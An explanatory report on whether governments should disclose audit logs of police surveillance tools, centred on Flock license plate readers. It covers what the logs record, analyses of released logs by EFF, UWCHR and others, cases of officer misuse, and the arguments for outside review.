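# Should governments have to disclose the audit logs of algorithmic surveillance tools, and what prevents it?

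## What does an audit log of a police surveillance tool record?

Police departments use software to find vehicles, match faces, locate gunfire, forecast crime and write reports. Many of these tools keep an audit log, which records who used the tool each time, when, what data they searched and what reason they gave. The log can be used later to check whether an officer used the tool properly. People in the United States disagree about who should be able to do that checking. Some police departments treat the logs as internal papers, while journalists and residents have obtained millions of entries by filing public records requests under freedom of information laws.

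License plate readers are cameras on poles, trailers or patrol cars. They photograph every passing vehicle and send the plate number, place, date and time to a central server, according to *Automated License Plate Readers* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and usually returns a "candidate list" of the closest matches. Some commercial services search billions of photos, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Gunshot detection uses microphones spread over a neighborhood. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and locates their source from the times they reach each microphone. Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. AI report writers transcribe body camera audio and turn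 the transcript into a draft police report. With Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, an officer can have that draft five minutes after the recording stops, according to the *Draft One User Guide*.

Most of the evidence about audit logs comes from license plate readers, especially those of one vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta. The company has about 120,000 cameras in the United States and scans some 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026).

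### From the camera to the log entry

A Flock camera photographs a passing car. Software reads the plate, records features such as make, color, bumper stickers or a roof rack, and stores the result as text in the company's central database. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), describes this process and the searches that follow.

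An officer can query the database in several ways. The ordinary search tool accepts a full or partial plate, or a description of the vehicle. The lookup tool takes a plate and shows where cameras across a state or the whole country have recorded it over the past 1 to 30 days. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Search Types*, a page on a website that collects released logs, also describes a visual search, which starts from a picture of a car, and a convoy search, which returns the plates that often appear near a given plate. Officers can also search some cameras for people by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* cites a query for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat".

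How far a query reaches depends on what other agencies have agreed to share. A department can open its cameras to one other department, to all those within a certain distance, to its whole state or to a national pool. Flock's system logs each query in the searching agency's organization audit, which records searches by that agency's staff, and in the network audit of every agency whose cameras the query covered. The network audit records all searches of an agency's cameras, whether by outsiders or by its own staff. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by the company's chief executive, describes these entries as permanent.

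A nationwide search therefore creates thousands of copies of the same log entry. Woodburn, Oregon, never had more than 23 cameras, yet its network audit recorded 3.3 million searches by 4,734 agencies in ten months of 2025, according to Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026). Only 306 of those searches were of Woodburn's cameras alone. A department that withholds its log can't keep its searches private if another department releases the same entries. When the police in Capitola, California, blacked out the reasons for outside searches, reporters recovered some of them by matching times and agency names against a log from Mukilteo, Washington. Santa Cruz Local's *A guide for California reporters and researchers* explains the method.

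### Reading one entry

The entry below is invented, including the officer, town and case, but its fields are real. They appear in descriptions by UWCHR and Santa Cruz Local and in Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. Both audits originally used the same columns, but Flock has since removed several from the network audit.

| Field | Invented entry | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
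| User | J. Marsh | Whether this officer had permission to search and was on duty |
| Agency | Harrow Falls Police Department | Whether the law lets this agency search these cameras |
| Search time | October 14, 2025, 11:52 p.m. | Whether the search fits the officer's shift and the date of the case |
| Time frame | Past 30 days | How much of the driver's past the officer asked to see |
| Networks searched | 6,104 | How many agencies' data the query covered |
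| Cameras searched | 81,350 | Whether so wide a search suits the stated reason |
| Plate | ABC1234 | Whose car it is, and how often anyone has searched for it |
| Reason | stolen vehicle | Whether law and department policy allow the purpose |
| Case number | 25-01187 | Whether the case exists and involves this car |
| Filters | Plate state: Ohio | How the officer narrowed the query |

Suppose a supervisor pulls case 25-01187 and finds that the owner of ABC1234 reported the car stolen at 11:30 that night. A careful reviewer might ask why the search covered 30 days when the car had gone missing within the hour, but nothing points to misuse. Suppose instead that the case is a noise complaint, Marsh was off duty, the car belongs to Marsh's former partner, and Marsh searched for the same plate on forty other nights. Each entry would still look ordinary by itself, and a reviewer would find the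 misuse only by comparing the entries with each other and with a duty roster, a vehicle registration and a case file.

Some fields are also more reliable than others. The system fills in the time, the account name and the number of cameras, but the reason and case number are only what the officer claims. Flock says that every search requires a reason, whereas Santa Cruz Local warns that the field may be blank. In Woodburn's count of 3.3 million searches, 971 had a blank reason and 56,886 had a single character, which can satisfy the requirement without explaining the search.

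Since December 2025, Flock has made officers pick an offense type from a menu, according to a message to California agencies (Flock Safety, 2026), and by September 2026 the menu had replaced the free-text reason. Flock will also require a case number by the end of 2026. Officers will be able to bypass this requirement in emergencies, but the system will flag each bypass for review. The case number is probably the more useful change, since a reviewer can look it up. The menu gives officers less room to reveal a search's real purpose. UWCHR points out that searches local police ran for the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were discovered only because officers had typed "ICE" or something similar as the reason.

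The account name also doesn't always identify the person who wanted the information. In the searches for ICE, the log showed the local officer's name but not the federal agent's. In August 2026, the police department of Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over accusations that included letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*).

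### What the log leaves out

The audits record searches but not their results. The Marsh entry, for example, doesn't show whether any camera had seen the car, or where. Since August 2025, Flock has let an agency filter its network audit to show only the searches that returned something from its own cameras. In Woodburn, fewer than one in 200 searches did so during September and October. The filter shows that a match occurred, but not what the officer saw.

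The log also doesn't record what happened after a search, and Woodburn's review shows how much work it takes to find out. Department staff went row by row through 2,805 searches, watchlist changes and outcome notes, grouped them into 354 investigations and read the police reports for each. Only 115 investigations had a report that stated what Flock had contributed. Flock helped in 81 of those and found nothing in the other 34. The department's summary gives a success rate of 70 percent, which is 81 out of 115. Out of all 354 investigations, the rate is 23 percent. The lower figure may be more accurate, because the department presumes that Flock probably didn't help when the reports don't state what it contributed.

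An audit log may also fail to show whether the tool was right. Flock's software attaches a confidence score to every plate it reads, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), but none of the published lists of audit fields includes that score. Langley, Flock's chief executive, puts errors at fewer than 9 per million alerts, but that figure counts only errors that a person noticed and reported. A correct reading can also lead police to the wrong person, and the log entry for such a search would look proper. TechSpot reports that a Florida woman spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera recorded her car near a fatal crash while police were looking for a similar vehicle.

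Officers can also put a plate on a watchlist, called a hotlist, and the system alerts them when a camera reads it. The organization audit covers searches, so Woodburn's staff had to use a separate event log to find out when officers had created hotlists. A traffic stop that began with a false alert might not appear in either audit.

### Logs, surveillance data, outcome data and documentation

Arguments about disclosure often confuse four kinds of record. Two of these are the audit log, which describes how the police used the tool, and the surveillance data, which is the photographs, plate numbers, places and times that the tool collected. Anyone who obtained the Marsh entry would learn that an officer was interested in ABC1234, but not where the car had been. An argument for disclosing the log doesn't automatically justify disclosing the surveillance data, because releasing the photographs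 and locations would expose every driver who passed a camera.

Flock describes its audit entries as permanent, but its default retention period for plate data was 30 days and is now 7 for new customers. Once the plate data is deleted, an auditor can't rerun a suspicious query and can see what it returned only if the officer or the department kept the results.

Outcome data records whether using the tool led to a correct match, a false match, a stop, an arrest or nothing. Most of it is in police reports and court files. Flock's software has a page where officers can enter outcomes, but Woodburn's officers had entered only a few.

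Documentation of the algorithm describes the tool in general: what data trained it, how often it errs, and what confidence score triggers an alert. Langley writes that Flock retrains its plate-reading models every week. To explain a misread plate from last spring, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, but the audit fields don't include it.

For other tools, the useful record is different. A facial recognition log needs to include the candidate list, because that list can send police to the wrong person. Gunshot detection runs continuously without queries, so its log needs to record each alert and what officers found at the scene. For AI report writing, the log mainly needs to show which words came from the software. Axon's product has an audit log, but EFF obtained examples and found that they revealed little about how officers used the product. If an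 officer generates several drafts from the same audio, an outsider can't tell whether the drafts differed. California's SB 524 addresses this by requiring police to keep the first AI draft and a record of the user and the footage, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### Forms of disclosure

Disclosure can range from letting a sergeant read a spreadsheet to publishing a file that anyone can download. The Marsh entry would look different in each case.

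In an internal review, the log stays inside the department. A supervisor can see all the fields and compare them with the roster and case files, so this is the best-informed check, but also the least independent. Software can help. Savannah learned of its problem from a Flock feature that flags unusual searches. A city can also check the department's internal reviews and publish its findings, as the City of Austin did with its police department's audits of plate reader use.

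A regulator or court outside the department can see the same fields. If it had the legal power to demand both the log and the case file, it could establish that case 25-01187 was a noise complaint without publishing Marsh's name or the plate. Vetted researcher access gives approved researchers non-public data under conditions on security and publication. They would be less interested in Marsh than in patterns across thousands of searches, so a code in place of the name would usually be enough.

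A redacted public release removes or masks some fields for everyone. More than 1,500 agencies run a Flock "transparency portal", a public web page that may include a shortened search log. The log replaces the officer's name with a code, and since October 2025 each agency has decided whether to include the reason, the case number, both or neither, according to Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*. If an agency includes neither, the Marsh entry shows little more than a code, a date and the number of cameras. *Flock vs. FOIA*, by van Pelt, reproduces a 2024 email about the portal log in which a Flock account manager told a California police chief that there was "nothing the public can gain from this report".

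Published totals omit the audit log's individual entries. City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* credits the system with 176 leads and 134 cleared cases in 2025, including 92 cleared by arrest. The audit log doesn't record these outcomes, but a resident can't trace the totals to particular searches or use them to find an improper one.

Full publication lets anyone read every field of every entry. Some departments have come close to this when answering records requests. For one agency, Have I Been Flocked?'s *Agency Records* lists 574 search records released with the operator's name and the stated reason, and 377 of them also include the plate. With all those fields public, any reader could spot Marsh's forty searches for one car but would also have the former partner's plate number.

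## What have outsiders found in the logs they obtained?

Outsiders study Flock searches using copies of the log that individual police departments have released. Even a small town's log can show a search made from the other side of the country. A records requester obtained logs from the Yakima and Prosser police departments in Washington state, and reporters learned from them that a Texas sheriff had searched for a woman who had had an abortion, according to 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*.

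### Protests and slurs in 12 million searches

The largest analysis comes from EFF, which in November 2025 published findings from more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies had logged between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF looked in the reason field for "protest" and related terms, and matched the dates to particular demonstrations. It found hundreds of such searches by more than 50 agencies. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Officers in Tempe, Arizona, gave "ATL No Kings Protest" as the reason (ATL means "attempt to locate"). They seem to have been looking for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period rather than for a known plate.

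The analysis shows that officers could search thousands of networks by typing only the word "protest", with no crime attached. It doesn't show that police search for protesters often, because hundreds of searches out of 12 million is fewer than one in ten thousand. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. An Arizona state officer logged three for "no kings rock threat", and police in Wichita, Kansas, logged 22 about a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests. EFF acknowledges that such searches concerned threats to protesters. EFF's count of agencies is also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 19 agencies ran searches linked to the No Kings rallies, but its list has 20 names and omits Spokane County, whose "no kings" searches EFF describes just below the list.

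In a second analysis that month, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had typed "roma" or a common slur for Romani people into hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur six times with the convoy search, which finds vehicles that travel together.

EFF then asked a sample of the departments to explain. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their two dozen searches were all part of one investigation into suspected contracting fraud, and conceded that the language was inappropriate. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended its 150-plus searches, saying detectives have to use the terms already attached to a case. EFF calls all of these searches racist by definition. That seems right where an ethnic word is the only reason logged. In the fraud and burglary cases, the entries are good evidence that officers label suspects by ethnicity, but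 they can't show whether ethnicity led officers to suspect anyone.

EFF's estimate of vague entries probably matters more than either count. About 20 percent of the searches, or roughly 2.4 million, had a reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, gave a narrower count in Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). In a national set of 11.4 million searches over six months, about 14.5 percent of reasons were only the word "investigation", and another 22,743 were only dots. For every search that EFF could link to a protest, officers ran more than two thousand with reasons too vague to show whether the search concerned a protest, a murder or a former spouse.

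### School districts, loud music and "LMAO"

EFF's follow-up in 2026 examined trivial uses. In May, it reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of the force's searches between January 2025 and March 2026, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. EFF also found 26 agencies that had run searches because of noise complaints, and several that had logged searches as background checks on job applicants.

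The Buford finding is the firmest in the follow-up because the district confirmed the practice and defended it as a way to catch residency fraud. The findings about background checks are less certain. When EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search logged as "Employment Background", the chief called the wording a poor choice and said the officer was investigating a possible protective order violation that a background check had turned up.

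*The High Crime of "LMAO"* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), published in September 2026, lists searches for which officers entered no meaningful reason. A police officer in Goshen typed "idk" and searched 82,413 cameras. An Oklahoma officer typed random characters and searched over 83,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras*, who adds that departments "counseled" a few officers at most. These entries suggest that officers didn't expect anyone to read the reason field, though an officer who typed "LMAO" may still have been looking for a stolen car.

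### "Had an abortion, search for female"

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, entered this reason for two searches. The first covered the past week on 17,684 cameras. The second covered the past month on 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, including some in Washington and Illinois, where state law protects abortion.

After 404 Media reported the second search, Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated his account, said she was a missing person whom the county had never investigated as a suspect, and accused critics of misleading the public.

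EFF then obtained the police report and a sworn affidavit by the lead detective. More than two weeks after the abortion, the woman's partner had reported her, and deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus." They collected the partner's photographs of the evidence and asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her. The office told them Texas law didn't allow it. A week later, she told the sheriff's office that the partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Prosecutors charged the partner over the assault.

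Both log entries listed the death investigation's case number, so EFF could show that the search was part of that investigation and not a separate missing person inquiry.

The sergeant who ran the searches did write in a report that colleagues had mentioned a large amount of blood, and that the purpose was to check on the woman and her children. But the sergeant wrote this on June 5, almost a month after the search and about a week after the story broke, and the detective's affidavit describes no blood. The records refute the claim that deputies never investigated the woman, but they don't show what the sergeant intended, and a welfare check and a criminal inquiry could have gone on together. Without the police report, the public would have had only the six words in the log's reason field and the sheriff's explanation of them.

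### Three routes into Washington's cameras

EFF's national data shows who searched, but not whether the cameras' owners had agreed. UWCHR's researchers were able to check this for particular departments in Washington state. In July 2025 they sent records requests to 48 agencies that use Flock, asking for each agency's organization audit, network audit and list of the organizations it shared its cameras with. They received records from 35 (the report's introduction says 31). By comparing the audits with the lists, they found three ways federal immigration agencies had accessed local data.

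The researchers call direct sharing the "front door". At least eight agencies had switched on this one-to-one sharing with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

The "back door" is access that the camera owner hadn't explicitly authorized. The network audits of at least ten police departments contained Border Patrol searches, although Border Patrol wasn't on those departments' sharing lists. Dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches of Washington cameras between May 9 and August 24, 2025. Some gave "immigration" as the reason, while others gave "narcotics trafficking" or just "investigation".

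In a "side door" search, a local officer runs a query for a federal agent as a favor. UWCHR found one clear case in Washington. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office searched 89 networks twice, giving "ICE" as the reason. Records of those searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Officers in other states ran thousands more searches of Washington cameras for reasons such as "ICE" and "criminal alien".

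In total, the logs showed Border Patrol searches at 17 agencies. That is one fewer than the eight and the ten combined, because two of the eight with direct sharing hadn't released their network audits, and the total also includes the Yakima County sheriff's office, for which UWCHR had no sharing list.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three routes than for others. Direct sharing appears in the departments' own settings, so it is hard to dispute. For the back door, the records UWCHR received didn't show whether each department had opted into Flock's national pool. UWCHR therefore couldn't tell whether Flock had given Border Patrol access without asking the departments or whether the departments had opted in without realizing who else was in the pool.

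UWCHR writes that the Yakima County searches done as favors "almost certainly" broke the state law against helping with civil immigration enforcement. This may be a little strong, since ICE also investigates crimes, though the log entry doesn't name one. Searches that other Washington police logged as "HSI assist" are even harder to classify. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) has traditionally worked on trafficking and child exploitation, but by 2025 the government had reportedly moved about 90 percent of its investigators to deportation work.

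Officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told Government Technology that they didn't know about the Border Patrol searches until the researchers notified them. Auburn and Lakewood had direct sharing switched on.

UWCHR found only three agencies whose logs showed neither Border Patrol searches nor searches run on behalf of immigration authorities: the Kittitas County sheriff and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia. It suggests that this is because they gave access only to Washington agencies. That explanation fits Mount Vernon and Olympia, but Kittitas County's sharing list included out-of-state organizations. The finding for Kittitas County also covers only July 2025.

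### Flock's reply

Flock Safety responded the next day in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), objecting that the researchers never contacted the company and that the report contains many inaccuracies. Flock says that every customer has complete control over sharing, that it "never shares customer data without their knowledge or permission", and that customers can end a sharing relationship at any time. It also says it had removed federal agencies from the statewide and national pools months earlier, and had introduced filters that block searches on immigration or reproductive healthcare where state law forbids them.

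In the statement, Flock doesn't dispute any particular search or name any of the ten departments. Its main claim is consistent with the logs only if opting into the national pool counts as permission for every agency in the pool, including a federal one that the department had no reason to expect there. There was also reason to doubt Flock's word on this point. Two months earlier, after journalists in Colorado found similar searches, it had disclosed a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, and conceded that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

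Flock also says it knows of no credible case in which anyone used its technology to prosecute a woman for reproductive healthcare. The Texas case is consistent with this only because the district attorney's office told deputies they couldn't charge the woman.

### Ten agencies in Northern California

The most recent of the large log studies, Secure Justice's *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1* (November 2026), counts which agencies searched the cameras of ten police and sheriff's departments. It doesn't use the reason field, so its method doesn't depend on what an officer chose to type. California's attorney general reads state law as barring police from sharing plate data with any out-of-state or federal agency. Under that reading, a search by such an agency raises a legal problem whatever its purpose.

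Secure Justice, a privacy group, requested logs from nine of the agencies and got the logs of the tenth, Elk Grove, from local campaigners. Users from other states or the federal government had searched the data of nine of the ten agencies.

| Agency | Out-of-state and federal share of outside searches | Known gap in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rohnert Park | 34.6% | |
| Auburn | 29.9% | |
| Lakeport | 17.7% | Incomplete |
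| Elk Grove | 16.7% | |
| Fort Bragg | 4.2% | Incomplete |
| Oroville | 3.7% | |
| Placer County Sheriff | 3.1% | |
| Rocklin | 0.85% | |
| Grass Valley | 0.0013% | Incomplete |
| Napa | 0% | April 2026 only |

In Rohnert Park, outside agencies made 1,924,949 searches. Of these, 665,365 (34.6 percent) came from other states or the federal government, and California agencies made the rest.

Adding up the ten agencies' figures would give the wrong total for the region, because one search can appear in several logs. If a detective in Houston runs one nationwide search that reaches seven of the ten agencies, each of the seven logs it, and the sum counts it seven times. The Houston police were the largest outside searcher for seven of the ten, so the duplication could be enormous. It would also make the combined out-of-state share too high, since Houston's search would count seven times while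 a neighboring town's search of only Rohnert Park's cameras would count once.

A researcher could try to remove the duplicates by matching entries on time, agency, officer and plate. That became harder on December 11, 2025, when Flock removed officers' names, plates and vehicle details from the network audit, according to a police department's reply that appears in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*.

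Comparing raw totals is also misleading because the logs cover anywhere from one month to about 55. Houston alone searched Auburn's data 991,211 times, more than all the out-of-state and federal searches of Rohnert Park's, yet Auburn has the lower percentage of such searches. Secure Justice therefore compares shares, which is better but still imperfect. A department that cut off other states last year would still show a high share if its log went back four years, and one with a short, recent log could show a low share after years of open access. Napa, for example, has used Flock since 2022, but when Secure Justice asked for logs from 2023 through 2025, the city produced only April 2026.

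A search of Rohnert Park's data also doesn't necessarily turn up a Rohnert Park driver. In Woodburn, fewer than one search in 200 returned anything from the town's own cameras. If a similar rate held in Rohnert Park, the 665,365 searches would have produced fewer than about 3,300 results. That would still be a lot of results from a kind of access the attorney general considers illegal.

### What a keyword search misses and what it wrongly includes

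Apart from Secure Justice's audit, most of these findings began with someone searching the reason field for a word. This takes little effort, even with millions of rows, and anyone with the same file can repeat it. Such a search turned up the Texas case, but the method catches only officers who were candid or careless enough to record what they were doing.

Vague entries are the largest gap in what the logs show. The Wisconsin Examiner found more than 6,700 searches in Waukesha County logged as "investigation" or a variant of it, and 806 logged as "f". The sheriff's department wouldn't explain "f", saying some of the investigations were still active. Case numbers might have helped, but that column was blank in the released file.

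Officers who want to hide improper searches have good reason to log routine purposes for them. An Indiana man who looked up his own license plate found dozens of searches, and WDRB reports that the logged reasons included "PATROL", a word that no list of suspicious keywords would include. Reporters in Florida exposed a deputy's alleged 300 searches for one woman by noticing unusual patterns in the audit data, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm. Looking for repeated searches catches misuse that keywords miss, but only if the logs include a field that identifies the officer or the car.

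Drop-down menus don't remove the problem. Many officers now select "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). Keyword searches are also useless where a department redacts the reason field. El Cajon, California, released more than 16 million rows of its network audit with every reason blacked out, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Data update* (2026).

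Keywords also produce false matches. A careless search for "ice" returns "police" and "office". Whole-word searches can produce false matches too, and EFF dropped one agency from its list of those that had used slurs after learning that the word was a person's name. EFF also left out "Romanian", and "traveler" without an ethnic modifier, though it believes many of those searches were biased, which makes its count more cautious but less complete. Errors can also occur after the search, and EFF had to withdraw a term it had mistakenly attributed to the police in Eugene, Oregon.

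Outsiders can't fully check EFF's counts because the group doesn't release its unredacted data. A staff attorney told 404 Media that EFF's policy is to protect the people police searched for.

Even a correct match doesn't prove that a search was unlawful. That depends on which law applied, whom the officer was looking for and what the officer already knew, and most of this is in the case file. For example, a Border Patrol officer ran seven searches for a motorist who had given agents the middle finger, then allegedly pulled in front of their vehicle and forced it to brake. The officer cited the federal statute on assaulting an officer, and prosecutors later charged the motorist. EFF presents this as an example of the agency targeting people who object to its tactics. Someone else could read the same entries as an ordinary investigation of dangerous driving, and the log doesn't contain enough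 information to show which reading is right.

Keyword findings are best treated as leads. They are strong evidence when a department confirms them, as Buford did, or when a case file supports them, as in Texas. They are a poor measure of how often misuse happens, and could overstate or understate it.

### What changed afterwards

Flock made several changes as the findings came out. Besides adding the filters and removing federal agencies from its pools, it now lets customers choose which offenses outside agencies may search for, so that a city can exclude immigration cases. By January 1, all police customers will also have to use a tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them, according to Rankin and Lauer. EFF notes that Flock's chief executive told the BBC he now agrees with civil liberties groups that police should need a case number.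 However, the filters, like the researchers' keywords, depend on what officers type. A filter can block a search that mentions abortion, but it would not have blocked the Texas sergeant's search if the sergeant had typed "investigation" instead.

Some police responses could make future logs less informative. After EFF asked about slurs, a representative of the Irvine police suggested that officers could "use a case number or use a different term", and Sacramento's police reminded staff to be mindful of how they document their reasons. Using a different term would only make such searches harder to find, though a case number would be an improvement. Waukesha's city police went further after reporters called, giving extra training to an officer who had entered just a dot as the reason for nearly 400 searches.

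Two members of Congress then opened an inquiry into Flock, and the Illinois secretary of state began an audit after learning that Customs and Border Protection had searched Illinois data, according to a December 2025 review by EFF. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued El Cajon for refusing to stop sharing plate data outside the state. In November 2025, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch sued San Jose over warrantless searches. Police there and elsewhere in California had searched the city's database 3,965,519 times in about a year.

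Lynnwood, Redmond and Stanwood were among the Washington cities that reconsidered their cameras after the UWCHR report, according to Sundberg (2025). DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions nationwide that canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August 2026. Flock says new contracts far outnumber cancellations.

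It is hard to say how much the log studies had to do with cities ending their contracts. EFF says campaigns built on its research ended contracts in Austin, Evanston and Eugene. But UWCHR's October 2025 report already listed Austin and Evanston among the cities that had canceled or suspended their contracts, so EFF's November findings on protests and slurs can't have been the reason in those two cities, though its earlier work may have been.

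Reviews of more California logs in 2026 had similar results. In June, *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reported that federal agencies had searched the San Francisco police department's plate data. In August, Redwood City's police admitted that wrong settings had let unauthorized agencies and Flock employees search the city's database at least 99 times in two years (de Moraes, 2026, *Redwood City Police admit to improper street camera data sharing*).

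The local newspaper in Tiburon, a small town north of San Francisco, audited the town's license-plate search logs and found that federally linked searches had continued after the town adopted safeguards (Hessel, 2026, *Ark audit finds federally linked license-plate searches continue after Tiburon's safeguards*). The newspaper asked the town who had approved access to its cameras. A day later, the town revised its policy and dropped both its requirement for a written request and its method for monthly audits.

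## Why not leave the checking to the police?

A police supervisor can compare a log entry with the duty roster and the case file, while an outsider usually has a spreadsheet with some columns missing. That is a good reason to leave the checking to police departments, and Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, thinks recent cases also support doing so. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), published in August, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. Langley replied, in The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". Whether he is right depends on how those officers were identified and how many others misused the readers without anyone noticing.

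### Searches that the target never sees

Most complaints about the police come from people who know what happened. A driver who is pulled over can file a grievance or hire a lawyer. But a license plate search gives the driver no sign that it took place, so the person with the most reason to complain usually doesn't know about it.

Marci Bakely spent months trying to work out how her former boyfriend knew where she had been. He was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. According to The Washington Post, she installed cameras around her home, checked her walls with a hidden-camera detector and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used a Flock camera and wouldn't look again. She believed he had done it only once, until she entered her license plate on the website Have I Been Flocked? and found hundreds of searches over about 13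 months, many between midnight and 4 a.m.

In August 2025 she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge called the chief's conduct "concerning" but refused, because she had no evidence of current stalking. The best evidence was in the search log of the department he ran. State investigators arrested him three months later, and he died before a trial.

Many of the other cases resemble Bakely's. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. This is the clearest argument for letting someone outside the department see the log. But it doesn't justify publishing every entry, since she needed only the entries about her own car. A right to ask who had searched for her car would have helped her just as much, without showing her plate number to strangers.

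### Departments with little reason to look

A department that finds misuse has to discipline one of its own and may lose the tool. Lufkin, Texas, disabled all its Flock cameras after an officer was indicted over more than 10,000 alleged searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Chandler, Arizona, stopped using Flock after its routine audit found one anomaly that police work couldn't explain, according to the city's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers*. Both cities acted responsibly, but a chief elsewhere who wants to keep the cameras might conclude that it is safer not to check for misuse too closely.

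Most of the evidence suggests neglect rather than concealment. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) describes records of 230,000 searches over two years in Norfolk, Virginia, which the group obtained by suing the city. Officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Until Flock changed its rules in August 2026, its automatic review of searches was optional, and only about a quarter to a third of agencies had turned it on. Thirteen states require police to audit their officers' use of plate readers, according to researchers at New York University's Policing Project cited by the Post.

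Sometimes the person in charge of checking is the one misusing the system. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor complained about the sheriff to the state attorney general. Over the next few weeks, the sheriff looked up his wife's car several times a day, according to The Washington Post. He argued he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general concluded that his office couldn't prove a crime, partly because Idaho has no specific offense of misusing a plate reader. The police chief and deputy chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, both resigned over alleged searches for the chief's ex-wife. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock. The detective had allegedly used Flock to follow someone too.

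These cases show that an internal audit depends on a chief who wants one, and that it is a poor check on the chief. They don't show that departments in general protect their officers. Nearly all the officers on the Institute for Justice's list of stalking cases lost their jobs and faced criminal charges.

### What voters and defendants don't know

City councils approve most plate reader contracts, and voters can replace the council. But they mostly have to rely on the police department's own account to judge whether the cameras are worth having. According to Chandler's statement, the anomaly was the first in three years of routine audits, and no member of the public had their privacy compromised. That may be entirely correct, but a resident can't tell whether three clean years reflect careful officers or a weak audit.

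An internal audit also checks searches against the department's policy, but voters may object to the policy itself. In Buford, Georgia, school police ran hundreds of searches to check where pupils lived. They had their district's approval, so an audit for misconduct would have found nothing wrong. A system's settings can also cause problems without any officer breaking a rule. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident learned through a records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's plate data. The city shut down its cameras and covered them.

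The number of searches, the stated reasons for them and a list of the agencies with access would mostly be enough for voters to make these judgments. Voters don't need officers' names or drivers' plates.

Defendants have a more specific problem. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) describes a federal case in Oklahoma that shows why it matters. A Tulsa County deputy parked beside a highway ran a passing Mazda's California plate through Flock and got more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month, including a short trip to the California border. He then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely, gave her a warning and held her until a police dog arrived. Officers searched the car, and prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute.

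On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock query and the extended stop had both violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. She threw out all the evidence officers gathered after the query began. The traffic stop itself was lawful, so a police report that mentioned only the driving offense would have looked complete. The deputy had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the query, but Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that he had not yet seen any violation. A reviewer could discover this only by comparing the time of the query with the time of the stop.

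Hill's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and most have reached the opposite conclusion. Three other federal courts in Oklahoma have held that plate reader queries aren't searches under the Fourth Amendment, and Flock expects Hill's decision to be overturned. A day after her ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over San Jose's cameras. Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2026 that limits police searches of phone location records held by technology companies. Experts quoted in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) said Hill's reasoning would influence other judges.

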